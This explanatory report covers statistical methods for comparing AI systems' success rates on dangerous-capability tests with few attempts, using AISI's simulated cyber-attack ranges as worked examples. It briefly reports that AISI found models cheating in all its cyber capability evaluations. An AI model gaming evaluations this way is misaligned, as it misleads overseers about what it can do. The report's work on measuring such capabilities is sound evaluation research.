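# Comparing AI systems on rare, high-stakes capabilities when test cases are few

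## What is being compared, and why are there so few test cases?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do things that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice build a weapon. Evaluators at AI companies and government institutes give the system one or more attempts at each task, or test case, such as attacking a simulated network. They often want to make comparisons, such as whether a new model is more capable than the last one, or whether the same model does worse in a deployment with fewer tools. Each comparison is between two success rates. A success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The usual statistical formulas for comparing these rates work well for large samples, but dangerous-capability tests often have only a handful of tasks and ten or so attempts, and at that size the formulas can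 give misleading results.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their release. In May 2026 it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which includes results for two of these models on a simulated attack against a corporate network named "The Last Ones". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

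The Last Ones is a cyber range, a mock network that experts build for practising attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a chain of 32 steps across 4 subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must take full control of it. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which evaluators count to measure computing effort. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network has no human defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off alarms.

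The 6 of 10 result comes from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint that AISI tested in April finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

In December 2026 AISI reported results on a harder range, "Zero Energy", a better-protected network with no planted route of attack. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The scores are far higher than in May, but the amount of evidence has hardly changed, with one network and about a dozen attempts for each Astra model.

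### Why the tests stay small

Good tasks take experts a long time to build. The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In May, AISI had only two ranges. Tasks in other specialist fields are also hard to build. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 annotated legal contracts estimated to have cost about $2 million, and FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians produced around 300 problems. FrontierMath has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

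Attempts are slow too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 15.4 hours, at $168. Twelve attempts of 42.6 hours, run one after another, would take about three weeks. Money is less of an obstacle. AISI puts a full 100-million-token attempt on a range at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models, so ten attempts cost under $1,000. That is cheap compared with building another network, which takes five months of expert work. Still, AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that teams can make fewer attempts as each one grows longer, and that rapid model releases leave less time to make them.

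A new task also needs a measure of its difficulty, usually the time human experts take to complete it. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its larger suite of shorter cyber tasks, and relies on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those. Even this coverage is better than common practice. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work at a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline.

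Secrecy further limits the number of test cases. Evaluators hide their tasks because a model trained on a test item may score well without having the skill. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's July 2026 evaluation programme uses datasets that developers cannot see. The precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder for evaluators to pool their test cases.

Success is also often rare because evaluators aim their tests at the edge of what systems can do. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. No model had a recorded solution to AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", until the newer Mythos checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. For the most serious capabilities, one success may be all that matters, so AISI's software for ending evaluations early requires more data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%. At a rate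 of 1%, a hundred attempts produce one success on average.

A test can have too few tasks without having too few successes, and vice versa. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed attempts on Zero Energy, but every attempt was on the same network. By contrast, a test with 500 varied questions has plenty of tasks, but if a system answers only 2 correctly, one or two more successes would change its estimated success rate a great deal. More attempts on one network make the success rate for that network more certain, but they don't show how the system would perform on a different one. On The Last Ones, the two models together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, so the lack of a second and third network is at least as serious a limit as the lack of successes.

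### What a success rate belongs to

A success rate reported for Mythos Preview applies to a particular checkpoint, tested with particular tools, instructions, token budget, starting position and scoring rule. Changing the budget alone can change the result. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, as it did for some older models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would presumably both have scored 0 of 10 and looked equally harmless. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so results at that budget may also understate what the models can do.

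Zero Energy offers two more examples. A router misconfiguration gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so their perfect records are for an easier problem than the one AISI designed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, so its record is 11 of 11 if the scoring rule drops interrupted attempts and 11 of 12 if it counts them as failures. The rule must also define what counts as a legitimate success, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

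A comparison of two models needs the same budget, tools and scoring on both sides. If these differ, a difference in results cannot be attributed to the models, though it may still be useful as a comparison of products, for instance to someone choosing between them.

### Four ways to express a difference

If system A's success rate is *a* and system B's is *b*, the difference is *a* − *b* and the ratio is *a*/*b*. The odds ratio is A's odds of success divided by B's, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 60%, for example, means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first row of this table treats the observed shares on The Last Ones as the true success rates, and the other two rows are invented.

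| Success rates of A and B | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 30 points | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 99% and 98% | 1 point | 1.01 | 2.02 |

In the first two rows, A is twice as likely as B to succeed. But over 1,000 attempts, A would have 300 more successes than B in the first row and 10 more in the second. The difference in success rates is the better guide to how much extra harm to expect from a given number of attempts. The ratio makes it easier to see that a rare capability is becoming less rare, which is hard to see from a gap of one percentage point. The odds ratio treats successes and failures alike, so it reflects the halved failure rate in the last row, which the plain ratio does not.

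The ratio and the odds ratio are undefined when the weaker system has no successes, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, because both require dividing by zero. The difference between the observed shares can still be calculated.

The fourth quantity is the probability that A's success rate is higher than B's, given the data. Bowyer and colleagues note that it is easy to compute with Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities such as a success rate. The calculation needs an assumption about how likely the various success rates were before the test, and the result can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose A succeeds in its only attempt and B fails in its only attempt. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is the better system is 5/6, or 83%. This probability also doesn't show how much better A is.

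### These tasks, or tasks like these

If AISI repeated The Last Ones ten thousand times with each model, it would know both success rates on that network almost exactly, but it would learn little about how the models would perform on another company's network. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things an evaluator might be estimating: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar items.

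The two require different calculations. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different draw of tasks would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the wider class. The Last Ones has only one network, so its data alone cannot be used to measure how much scores vary from network to network, which an estimate of generalized accuracy requires.

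The choice of tasks seems to matter. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The name of a class can also mislead. The earlier Mythos checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, the range that represents attacks on operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). But the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

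Which quantity matters depends on the claim. One completed attack on The Last Ones is enough to show that a system can take over that network under the test conditions. AISI went further and concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on expert judgement that The Last Ones resembles such networks, and that judgement cannot be checked by repeating the test.

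### The vocabulary of uncertainty

The observed share of successes only estimates the true success rate, and a confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. Suppose a system succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts and a standard procedure gives a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 70%. The 95% is how often the procedure produces a range that contains the true success rate. If a hundred teams each made 20 attempts with the same system and used this procedure, about 95 of them would get such a range, but no team could tell from its own attempts whether it was one of them.

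Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value, and it can be lower than the stated level. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They drew success rates at random, generated artificial test results from them, and counted how often each type of interval contained the rate that had produced the data. If a "95%" procedure's intervals contain the true rate in 880 of 1,000 simulated tests, its coverage is 88% and its intervals are too narrow.

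A prior is the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The simplest prior for a success rate treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one successful attempt, higher values become more likely, and the 95% credible interval runs from 16% to 99%. Given that prior and that one success, the rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The interval depends on the prior, so an analyst who had thought success nearly impossible would get a lower range from the same attempt.

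A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no difference between the systems. Suppose A succeeds in all three of its attempts and B fails in all three. If the systems were equally good, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six attempts, which gives 20 possible arrangements. In two of the 20, one system has all three successes, so the p-value is 10%. This does not mean there is a 10% chance that the systems are equal, because the calculation assumes that they are.

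Power is the probability that a planned test detects a difference of a stated size. By convention, researchers count a difference as detected when the p-value is below 5%. With three attempts per system, the power is zero even if A always succeeds and B always fails, because the most lopsided result possible has a p-value of 10%. With four attempts each, only a score of 4 to 0 gives a p-value below 5% (about 3%). If A's true success rate is 90% and B's is 10%, that score occurs in only 43% of experiments, so the test would miss this very large difference more than half the time.

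## How uncertain is one system's success rate after a few attempts?

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Several methods can calculate a confidence interval from counts like these. They give nearly the same interval when there are thousands of attempts, but their results differ when there are only ten, and the formula in most textbooks is unreliable with so few.

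All of these methods assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success. This assumption is reasonable for ten fresh runs of one checkpoint on one network, but not for benchmark questions that come in related groups.

### The textbook interval

Let *n* be the number of attempts, *x* the number of successes, *p* the true success rate and p̂ = *x*/*n* the observed success rate. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, a single score has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). When the attempts are independent, the average of the *n* scores, which is p̂, has mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

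According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), even though the individual scores are only ever 0 or 1. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. So in about 95% of repeated experiments p̂ lies within that distance of *p*, which means that *p* lies within that distance of p̂. The standard deviation depends on the unknown *p*, so the last step puts p̂ in its place. The result is an estimated standard deviation, the standard error, and the textbook interval (also called the Wald interval) extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share:

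p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*)

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its success rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 14.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 58.4%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval from 29.6% to 90.4%.

Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, recommends this method for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He justifies it for tests with many questions, and the smallest test in his examples has 164. Problems arise when evaluators apply the formula to ten attempts.

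### Where the formula breaks down

If every attempt fails, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If every attempt succeeds, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy would therefore imply that it is certain never to fail there, and so would a single success in a single attempt.

The limits can also fall below 0% or above 100%. One success in ten gives an interval from −9% to 29%, and nine in ten gives 71% to 109%. With ten attempts, this happens for scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9. Including 0 and 10, six of the 11 possible scores give a visibly wrong interval. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and on a mathematics competition with 15 problems.

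Cutting off the impossible part of the range would hide the problem without fixing it, because the formula also fails when the interval looks normal. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 50%. With ten attempts, the textbook interval contains 50% only if the system scores between 3 and 7. A score of 2, for example, gives an upper limit of 45%. The probability of scoring between 3 and 7 is 89.1%, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 89.1% of the time, even at the success rate where the normal curve should fit best. Coverage is much worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 5%, all ten attempts fail about 60% of the time, and the interval is then 0% to 0%, which doesn't contain 5%.

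Some analysts replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution, a standard correction for small samples. For ten attempts, the multiplier is 2.26. This widens the interval unless the system succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt, in which case the standard error is zero and the interval still has no width.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula. A computer treats the ten recorded results as the whole population, draws ten of them at random with replacement, and calculates the share of successes. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of those shares forms the interval. Miller notes that OpenAI's evaluation framework computes standard errors by bootstrapping, but he considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages.

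For pass-or-fail results, the bootstrap repeats the textbook formula's mistake. Each draw has probability p̂ of being a success, so the resampled success rates vary as if the true rate were exactly p̂. If all ten attempts fail, every resample also contains ten failures, and the interval again has zero width. With 3 successes in 10, about 2.8% of resamples contain no successes, which is just enough to put the lower limit of a 95% interval at 0%. But the true rate can't be 0%, because the system has already succeeded three times.

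Drawing more resamples doesn't fix intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 for each dataset, and their intervals were still too narrow. Resampling ten results only reuses those ten, so it adds no information about how a different ten might have turned out.

### Intervals that suit small counts

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but drops the step that puts p̂ in place of *p*. It tests each candidate success rate using the standard deviation that the candidate itself implies, and keeps the candidate if the observed share is within 1.96 of those standard deviations. Take a system that fails all ten attempts. If its true rate were 20%, the standard deviation would be 12.6 points, and the observed 0% would be 1.6 standard deviations away, so 20% stays in the interval. A rate of 30% would put the result 2.1 standard deviations away, so 30% is out. The cut-off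 is at 28%. Solving for the cut-offs in general gives this formula, in which *z* is 1.96:

(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*/(*n* + *z*²)) × √(*n*p̂(1 − p̂) + *z*²/4)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is centred on 4.92/13.84, or 35.6%, and extends 24.8 points either side, from 10.8% to 60.3%. The centre is closer to 50% than the observed share because *z*² is almost 4, so the formula behaves much as if the system had made four more attempts and succeeded in two. The Agresti–Coull interval, the easiest good method to do by hand, uses this as a shortcut by adding two successes and two failures and then applying the textbook formula.

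The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal curve and uses exact probabilities for the number of successes. Its two limits solve these equations:

- lower limit: the success rate at which the probability of *x* or more successes is 2.5%
- upper limit: the success rate at which the probability of *x* or fewer successes is 2.5%

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. Three or more successes would be very surprising if the true rate were below 6.7%, as would three or fewer if it were above 65.2%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true success rate, and some regulators require it for this reason, according to Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The guarantee requires a wider interval. Thulin shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson interval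 by about 1/*n* on average, which is 10 percentage points at ten attempts and 1 point at a hundred.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, usually a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Updating a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior on *x* successes in *n* attempts adds the successes to *a* and the failures to *b*, which gives a Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) distribution. The 95% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of this updated distribution.

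The uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After 3 successes in 10 attempts, it becomes Beta(4, 8), which gives a credible interval of 10.9% to 61.0%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It pulls the estimate less towards 50% because it in effect adds half a success and half a failure to the data, while the uniform prior adds one of each.

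| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1.6% to 58.4% | 29.6% to 90.4% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 60% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| Agresti–Coull | 10.6% to 60.8% | 31.2% to 83.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 9.3% to 60.6% | 30.4% to 84.7% |

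Apart from Clopper–Pearson, the small-sample methods agree to within two percentage points. All of them give ranges at least about 50 points wide, so after ten attempts the choice of method matters far less than the shortage of data. GPT-5.5's true success rate on this attack might be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

The choice between the two priors matters more when successes are rare. After 1 success in 10, the lower limit is 2.3% with the uniform prior, about twice the 1.1% given by the Jeffreys prior. An analyst who reports a lower limit on how often a dangerous capability occurs should therefore name the prior.

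The Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy runs from 76% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's interval runs from 74% to 100% if the scoring rule excludes the interrupted attempt, and from 65% to 99% if the rule counts it as a failure.

### Testing the methods on simulated data

For their coverage simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), or 80,000 in all. Five repeats of the simulations with new random numbers gave almost identical results.

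With small samples, the 95% textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Even with 100 results, the textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval contained it more than 95% of the time. The textbook and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

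Much of the shortfall comes from the zero-width intervals. When true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, every possible score is equally likely. With three attempts, two of the four possible scores (0 and 3) give a zero-width interval, so the textbook method's intervals can contain the true rate at most half the time. With ten attempts, two of the 11 possible scores do, which caps coverage at 82%. With 100 attempts, two of 101 do, which accounts for most of the 2.5-point shortfall.

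This design favours the Bayesian method over the Wilson interval. The main experiments draw the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is the prior that the Bayesian intervals assume. When the prior matches the distribution of true rates, a 95% credible interval must contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, so the good result only confirms that the code works.

The team checked what happens when the prior is wrong. They drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%, but kept the uniform prior for the analysis. The credible intervals were too wide at small sample sizes, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as the data grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 datasets for each, and found much the same pattern. These checks are reassuring for ordinary benchmarks, but none used a true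 rate close to zero, where the rates for many dangerous capabilities would lie. With a uniform prior and ten failures in ten attempts, the credible interval starts at 0.23%, so it excludes a true rate of 0.1%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the same methods under harsher conditions. He used 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, more than half of them within ten points of an extreme. With 15 results, the textbook and bootstrap intervals both averaged about 69% coverage, against 96% for Wilson and Jeffreys. In the worst combination of success rate and sample size, textbook and bootstrap coverage fell to 17%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the truth. The gap was smaller there, about 85% against 95% or more, presumably because fewer of the real scores were extreme. He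 advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items and recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude every result on The Last Ones. That cutoff seems too strict for a single success rate, since the Wilson interval works reasonably well at ten attempts and a reader without an interval will probably take the 30% at face value.

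*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals for AI agents with as few as three runs per task. After 1 success in 3 runs, the interval is 6% to 79%, which reflects the uncertainty accurately but rules out very little.

A method with good average coverage can still have low coverage at some true success rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wilson coverage fell as low as 89%, with 11 results and a true rate of 95%. Coverage can fall further when success is very rare. Suppose a system's true success rate is 1.7%. In ten attempts it has a 16% chance of succeeding at least once, and after one success the Wilson interval starts at 1.8%, just above the true rate. Coverage is therefore only 84%. The interval misses the true rate by very little in this example, but an evaluator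 who needs at least 95% coverage at every possible rate, for instance because a safety threshold depends on it, should use Clopper–Pearson, whose interval after 1 success in 10 starts at 0.25%.

### Is there a safe sample size for the textbook method?

Bowyer and colleagues favor alternatives to the textbook method even for large tests. They accept that the textbook method works well when its assumptions hold, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply, perform no worse on large tests and perform much better on small ones. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance whether a test is large enough for the textbook method, because that depends on the circumstances.

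Older work in statistics supports them. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the textbook interval and found that it rises and falls as the sample grows. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 attempts, 90.4% with 18, and only 91.9% with 40. The test with 40 attempts satisfies common rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five or ten expected successes and as many expected failures.

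For rare events the jumps are larger and come later. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then drops to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the number of successes must be a whole number. After exactly one success in 591 attempts, the interval just reaches 0.5%, but with 592 attempts it ends just below 0.5%. About 15% of tests end with exactly one success, so all of those intervals now miss the true rate. An evaluator who ran nearly 600 attempts on a rare capability could reasonably think the sample was large and still get a badly misleading interval.

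Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 attempts. Above 40, they recommend Agresti–Coull because it is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. Software can compute a Wilson interval in one line of code, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula for a single success rate, whatever the number of attempts.

### Standard errors and 95% intervals in charts

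Published charts often add error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score. If the normal approximation holds, only about 68% of such bars contain the true value. Arawjo argues in the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers treat these bars as if they were almost certain to contain it. According to the post, Google DeepMind has published scores with standard errors, Scale AI gives a "±" without explaining it, and METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, is unusual in publishing clearly labelled 95% intervals.

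The choice of error bar can change how readers interpret the results on The Last Ones. Bars extending one standard error either side of the success rate run from 15.5% to 44.5% for GPT-5.5, which scored 30%, and from 44.5% to 75.5% for Mythos Preview, which scored 60%. These bars would meet almost exactly end to end in a chart, and many readers would conclude that Mythos Preview was clearly better. The 95% Wilson intervals, however, overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two systems differ, which takes an interval for the difference itself, but the wider bars are less likely to make readers overconfident in a comparison based on 20 attempts.

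Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. This suits a table of large benchmarks, where two standard errors either side of the score give a rough 95% interval. With ten attempts, the same calculation reproduces the textbook interval and its faults, and after ten failures the standard error would be zero. A "±" also implies that the interval is symmetric, whereas the Wilson interval for 3 of 10 reaches 19 points below the observed share and 30 points above it. For small tests it is better to print both limits, the name of the method and the raw counts, as in "3 of 10 (95% Wilson interval: 11% to 60%)". Readers can then use the counts to calculate an interval by another method.

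## When is a difference between two systems more than chance?

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but two equally capable models could differ by 30 percentage points by chance. A significance test calculates how often they would differ by at least that much, while an interval for the difference shows how large the true gap might be. Bayesian statistics can give the probability that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. By all three methods, these 20 attempts are only weak evidence that it is.

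### Fisher's exact test

Suppose both models have the same success rate *p* on this network. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. Any particular arrangement of nine successes and 11 failures has probability *p*⁹(1 − *p*)¹¹, so all the arrangements are equally likely, whatever *p* is. We can therefore calculate how likely a given difference between the models is by counting the arrangements that produce it.

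There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts. To get the observed result, six must fall among Mythos Preview's ten attempts (210 ways) and three among GPT-5.5's ten (120 ways). That makes 210 × 120, or 25,200 arrangements, which is 15.0% of the total. The same counting works for every other way of splitting the nine successes:

| Split of the nine successes | Arrangements | Probability | Two-sided p-value |
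|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 52,920 | 31.5% | 100% |
| 6 to 3 | 25,200 | 15.0% | 37% |
| 7 to 2 | 5,400 | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 450 | 0.27% | 0.55% |
| 9 to 0 | 10 | 0.006% | 0.01% |

The arrangements and probabilities cover only results with Mythos Preview ahead. Adding the last four rows gives an 18.5% chance that Mythos Preview would get six or more of the nine successes. GPT-5.5 would be equally likely to get six or more, so the two-sided p-value is 37%. Two equal models would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such experiments.

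The one-sided p-value of 18.5% is appropriate only if the evaluator decided before the test to look for a difference in one direction, for instance when checking whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores halves the p-value without adding evidence.

### The probability that one model is better

With a uniform prior, Mythos Preview's success rate has a Beta(7, 5) distribution after the test and GPT-5.5's has a Beta(4, 8) distribution. The exact probability that Mythos Preview's rate is higher is 90%. A computer can estimate this by drawing a few thousand pairs of rates from the two distributions and counting how often Mythos Preview's is larger.

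A p-value of 37% and a probability of 90% are compatible because they measure different things. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the models are equal. The 90% is the Bayesian probability, given the data, that one particular model is better. The Bayesian calculation leaves out the possibility that the models are exactly equal, because its uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of zero.

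The result can depend heavily on the prior. If an analyst starts with a 50% chance that the two rates are identical and otherwise uses uniform priors, the probabilities after the test are 46% that the rates are identical, 48% that Mythos Preview is better and 5% that GPT-5.5 is better. Exact equality is implausible for models from two different companies, so the 90% from the uniform prior is more reasonable here. Equality is much more plausible for two deployments of the same model, and the uniform prior would then overstate the case for a difference.

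Bowyer and colleagues cite the statistician Patricia Altham, who showed in 1969 that Fisher's test corresponds to a much harsher prior than the uniform one. This prior in effect adds a failure but no success to the record of the model that appears better, and a success but no failure to the other's. With it, the probability that Mythos Preview is better falls to 81.5%. The remaining 18.5% is exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value.

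### Why Fisher's test is conservative

Researchers who use a 5% threshold expect to declare a difference between two equal systems about 5% of the time. Fisher's test does so less often because only certain p-values are possible. If two systems get ten attempts each and succeed nine times in total, an 8–1 split gives a p-value of 0.55%, and a 7–2 split gives 7.0%. Only 8–1 and 9–0 splits fall below the threshold, and equal systems produce those 0.55% of the time. Across all possible totals, two systems that each succeed half the time would differ significantly in only 1.3% of experiments of this size.

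Statisticians call a test that rarely raises false alarms conservative, but it isn't necessarily the safe choice, because it also misses more real differences. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the missed difference may be that a new model is much better at attacking networks.

Barnard's test, which the British statistician George Barnard proposed in the 1940s, reduces the problem by not treating the total number of successes as fixed. AISI decided to make ten attempts with each model, but it didn't decide that nine would succeed. The test works like this:

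1. Rank every possible pair of scores by the gap between the two models divided by its standard error.
2. For one possible value of the shared success rate, add up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed pair.
3. Repeat for every shared rate from 0% to 100%, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

For 6 against 3, the largest sum is 26%, at a shared rate of 50%. Boschloo's test follows the same steps but ranks the pairs by their Fisher p-values. It also gives 26% here, and its p-value is never higher than Fisher's.

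With three attempts per system, Fisher's and Barnard's tests can lead to opposite conclusions. If one system succeeds every time and the other never does, Fisher's p-value is 10% and Barnard's is 3.1%, on either side of the usual 5% threshold. If both systems have a true success rate of 50%, six attempts produce exactly three successes 31% of the time, and in a tenth of those cases one system has all three. Fisher's p-value is that tenth alone, while Barnard's multiplies it by the 31%. Fisher's defenders object that the 31% is irrelevant, because once three successes have occurred, experiments with some other total have no bearing on which system is better. Others hold that a false-alarm rate should cover every result the planned experiment could have produced.

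Boschloo's test seems the better default for evaluations with a fixed number of attempts, since it limits false alarms to the same 5% and detects more real differences. SciPy, a free Python library, includes all three tests. The evaluator should choose a test before seeing the scores, because a borderline result can be significant under one test but not another.

### An interval for the difference

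A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. Newcombe's interval does, using the Wilson limits for each system. Let â and b̂ be the observed success rates of A and B, with *l* and *u* for the lower and upper Wilson limits of each:

- lower limit: (â − b̂) − √((â − *l*ₐ)² + (*u*_b − b̂)²)
- upper limit: (â − b̂) + √((*u*ₐ − â)² + (b̂ − *l*_b)²)

The true difference is smallest if A's true rate is near its lower limit and B's is near its upper limit, so the first formula uses the distances from the observed rates to these limits. It takes the square root of the sum of their squares instead of simply adding them, because independent errors are unlikely to both be that large in the same experiment.

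Mythos Preview's observed rate of 60% is 28.7 points above its lower limit, and GPT-5.5's rate of 30% is 30.3 points below its upper limit. The formula combines these distances into 41.8 points. Subtracting that from the observed difference of 30 points gives a lower limit of about −12 points for the difference, and the upper limit is 60 points. The data are therefore consistent both with GPT-5.5 being slightly better and with Mythos Preview succeeding far more often.

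Newcombe's interval also works when the textbook interval shrinks to a single point. Both Astra models had perfect records on Zero Energy, so the textbook interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the models are certain to be equal. Newcombe's runs from −24 to 26 points.

Checking whether the intervals for two systems' success rates overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose Mythos Preview had succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. Its interval and GPT-5.5's would still have overlapped between 49% and 60%, but the Newcombe interval for the difference would have run from 7 to 74 points, which excludes zero. Barnard's test would also have found a significant difference, with a p-value of 4.1%, while Fisher's would have given 7.0%. When the methods disagree like this, the evidence is borderline and should be reported as such, whichever method is used.

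Bowyer and colleagues extended their coverage simulations to two systems. With small samples, textbook intervals for the difference contained the true value far less often than their stated confidence level implies. This is partly because the interval has zero width when each system passes all or none of its attempts. With three attempts per system, that happens in a quarter of the simulated datasets, so coverage can't exceed 75%. Bayesian intervals for both the difference and the odds ratio had close to the stated coverage at every sample size, though the true rates were again drawn from the same prior the method assumes. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test contained the true value more often than stated, especially with small samples.

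The team recommends Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. They say Newcombe's interval is better than the textbook one but harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. The difficulty seems overstated, since anyone with the Wilson limits can finish the calculation on a pocket calculator.

### The smallest p-value a test can reach

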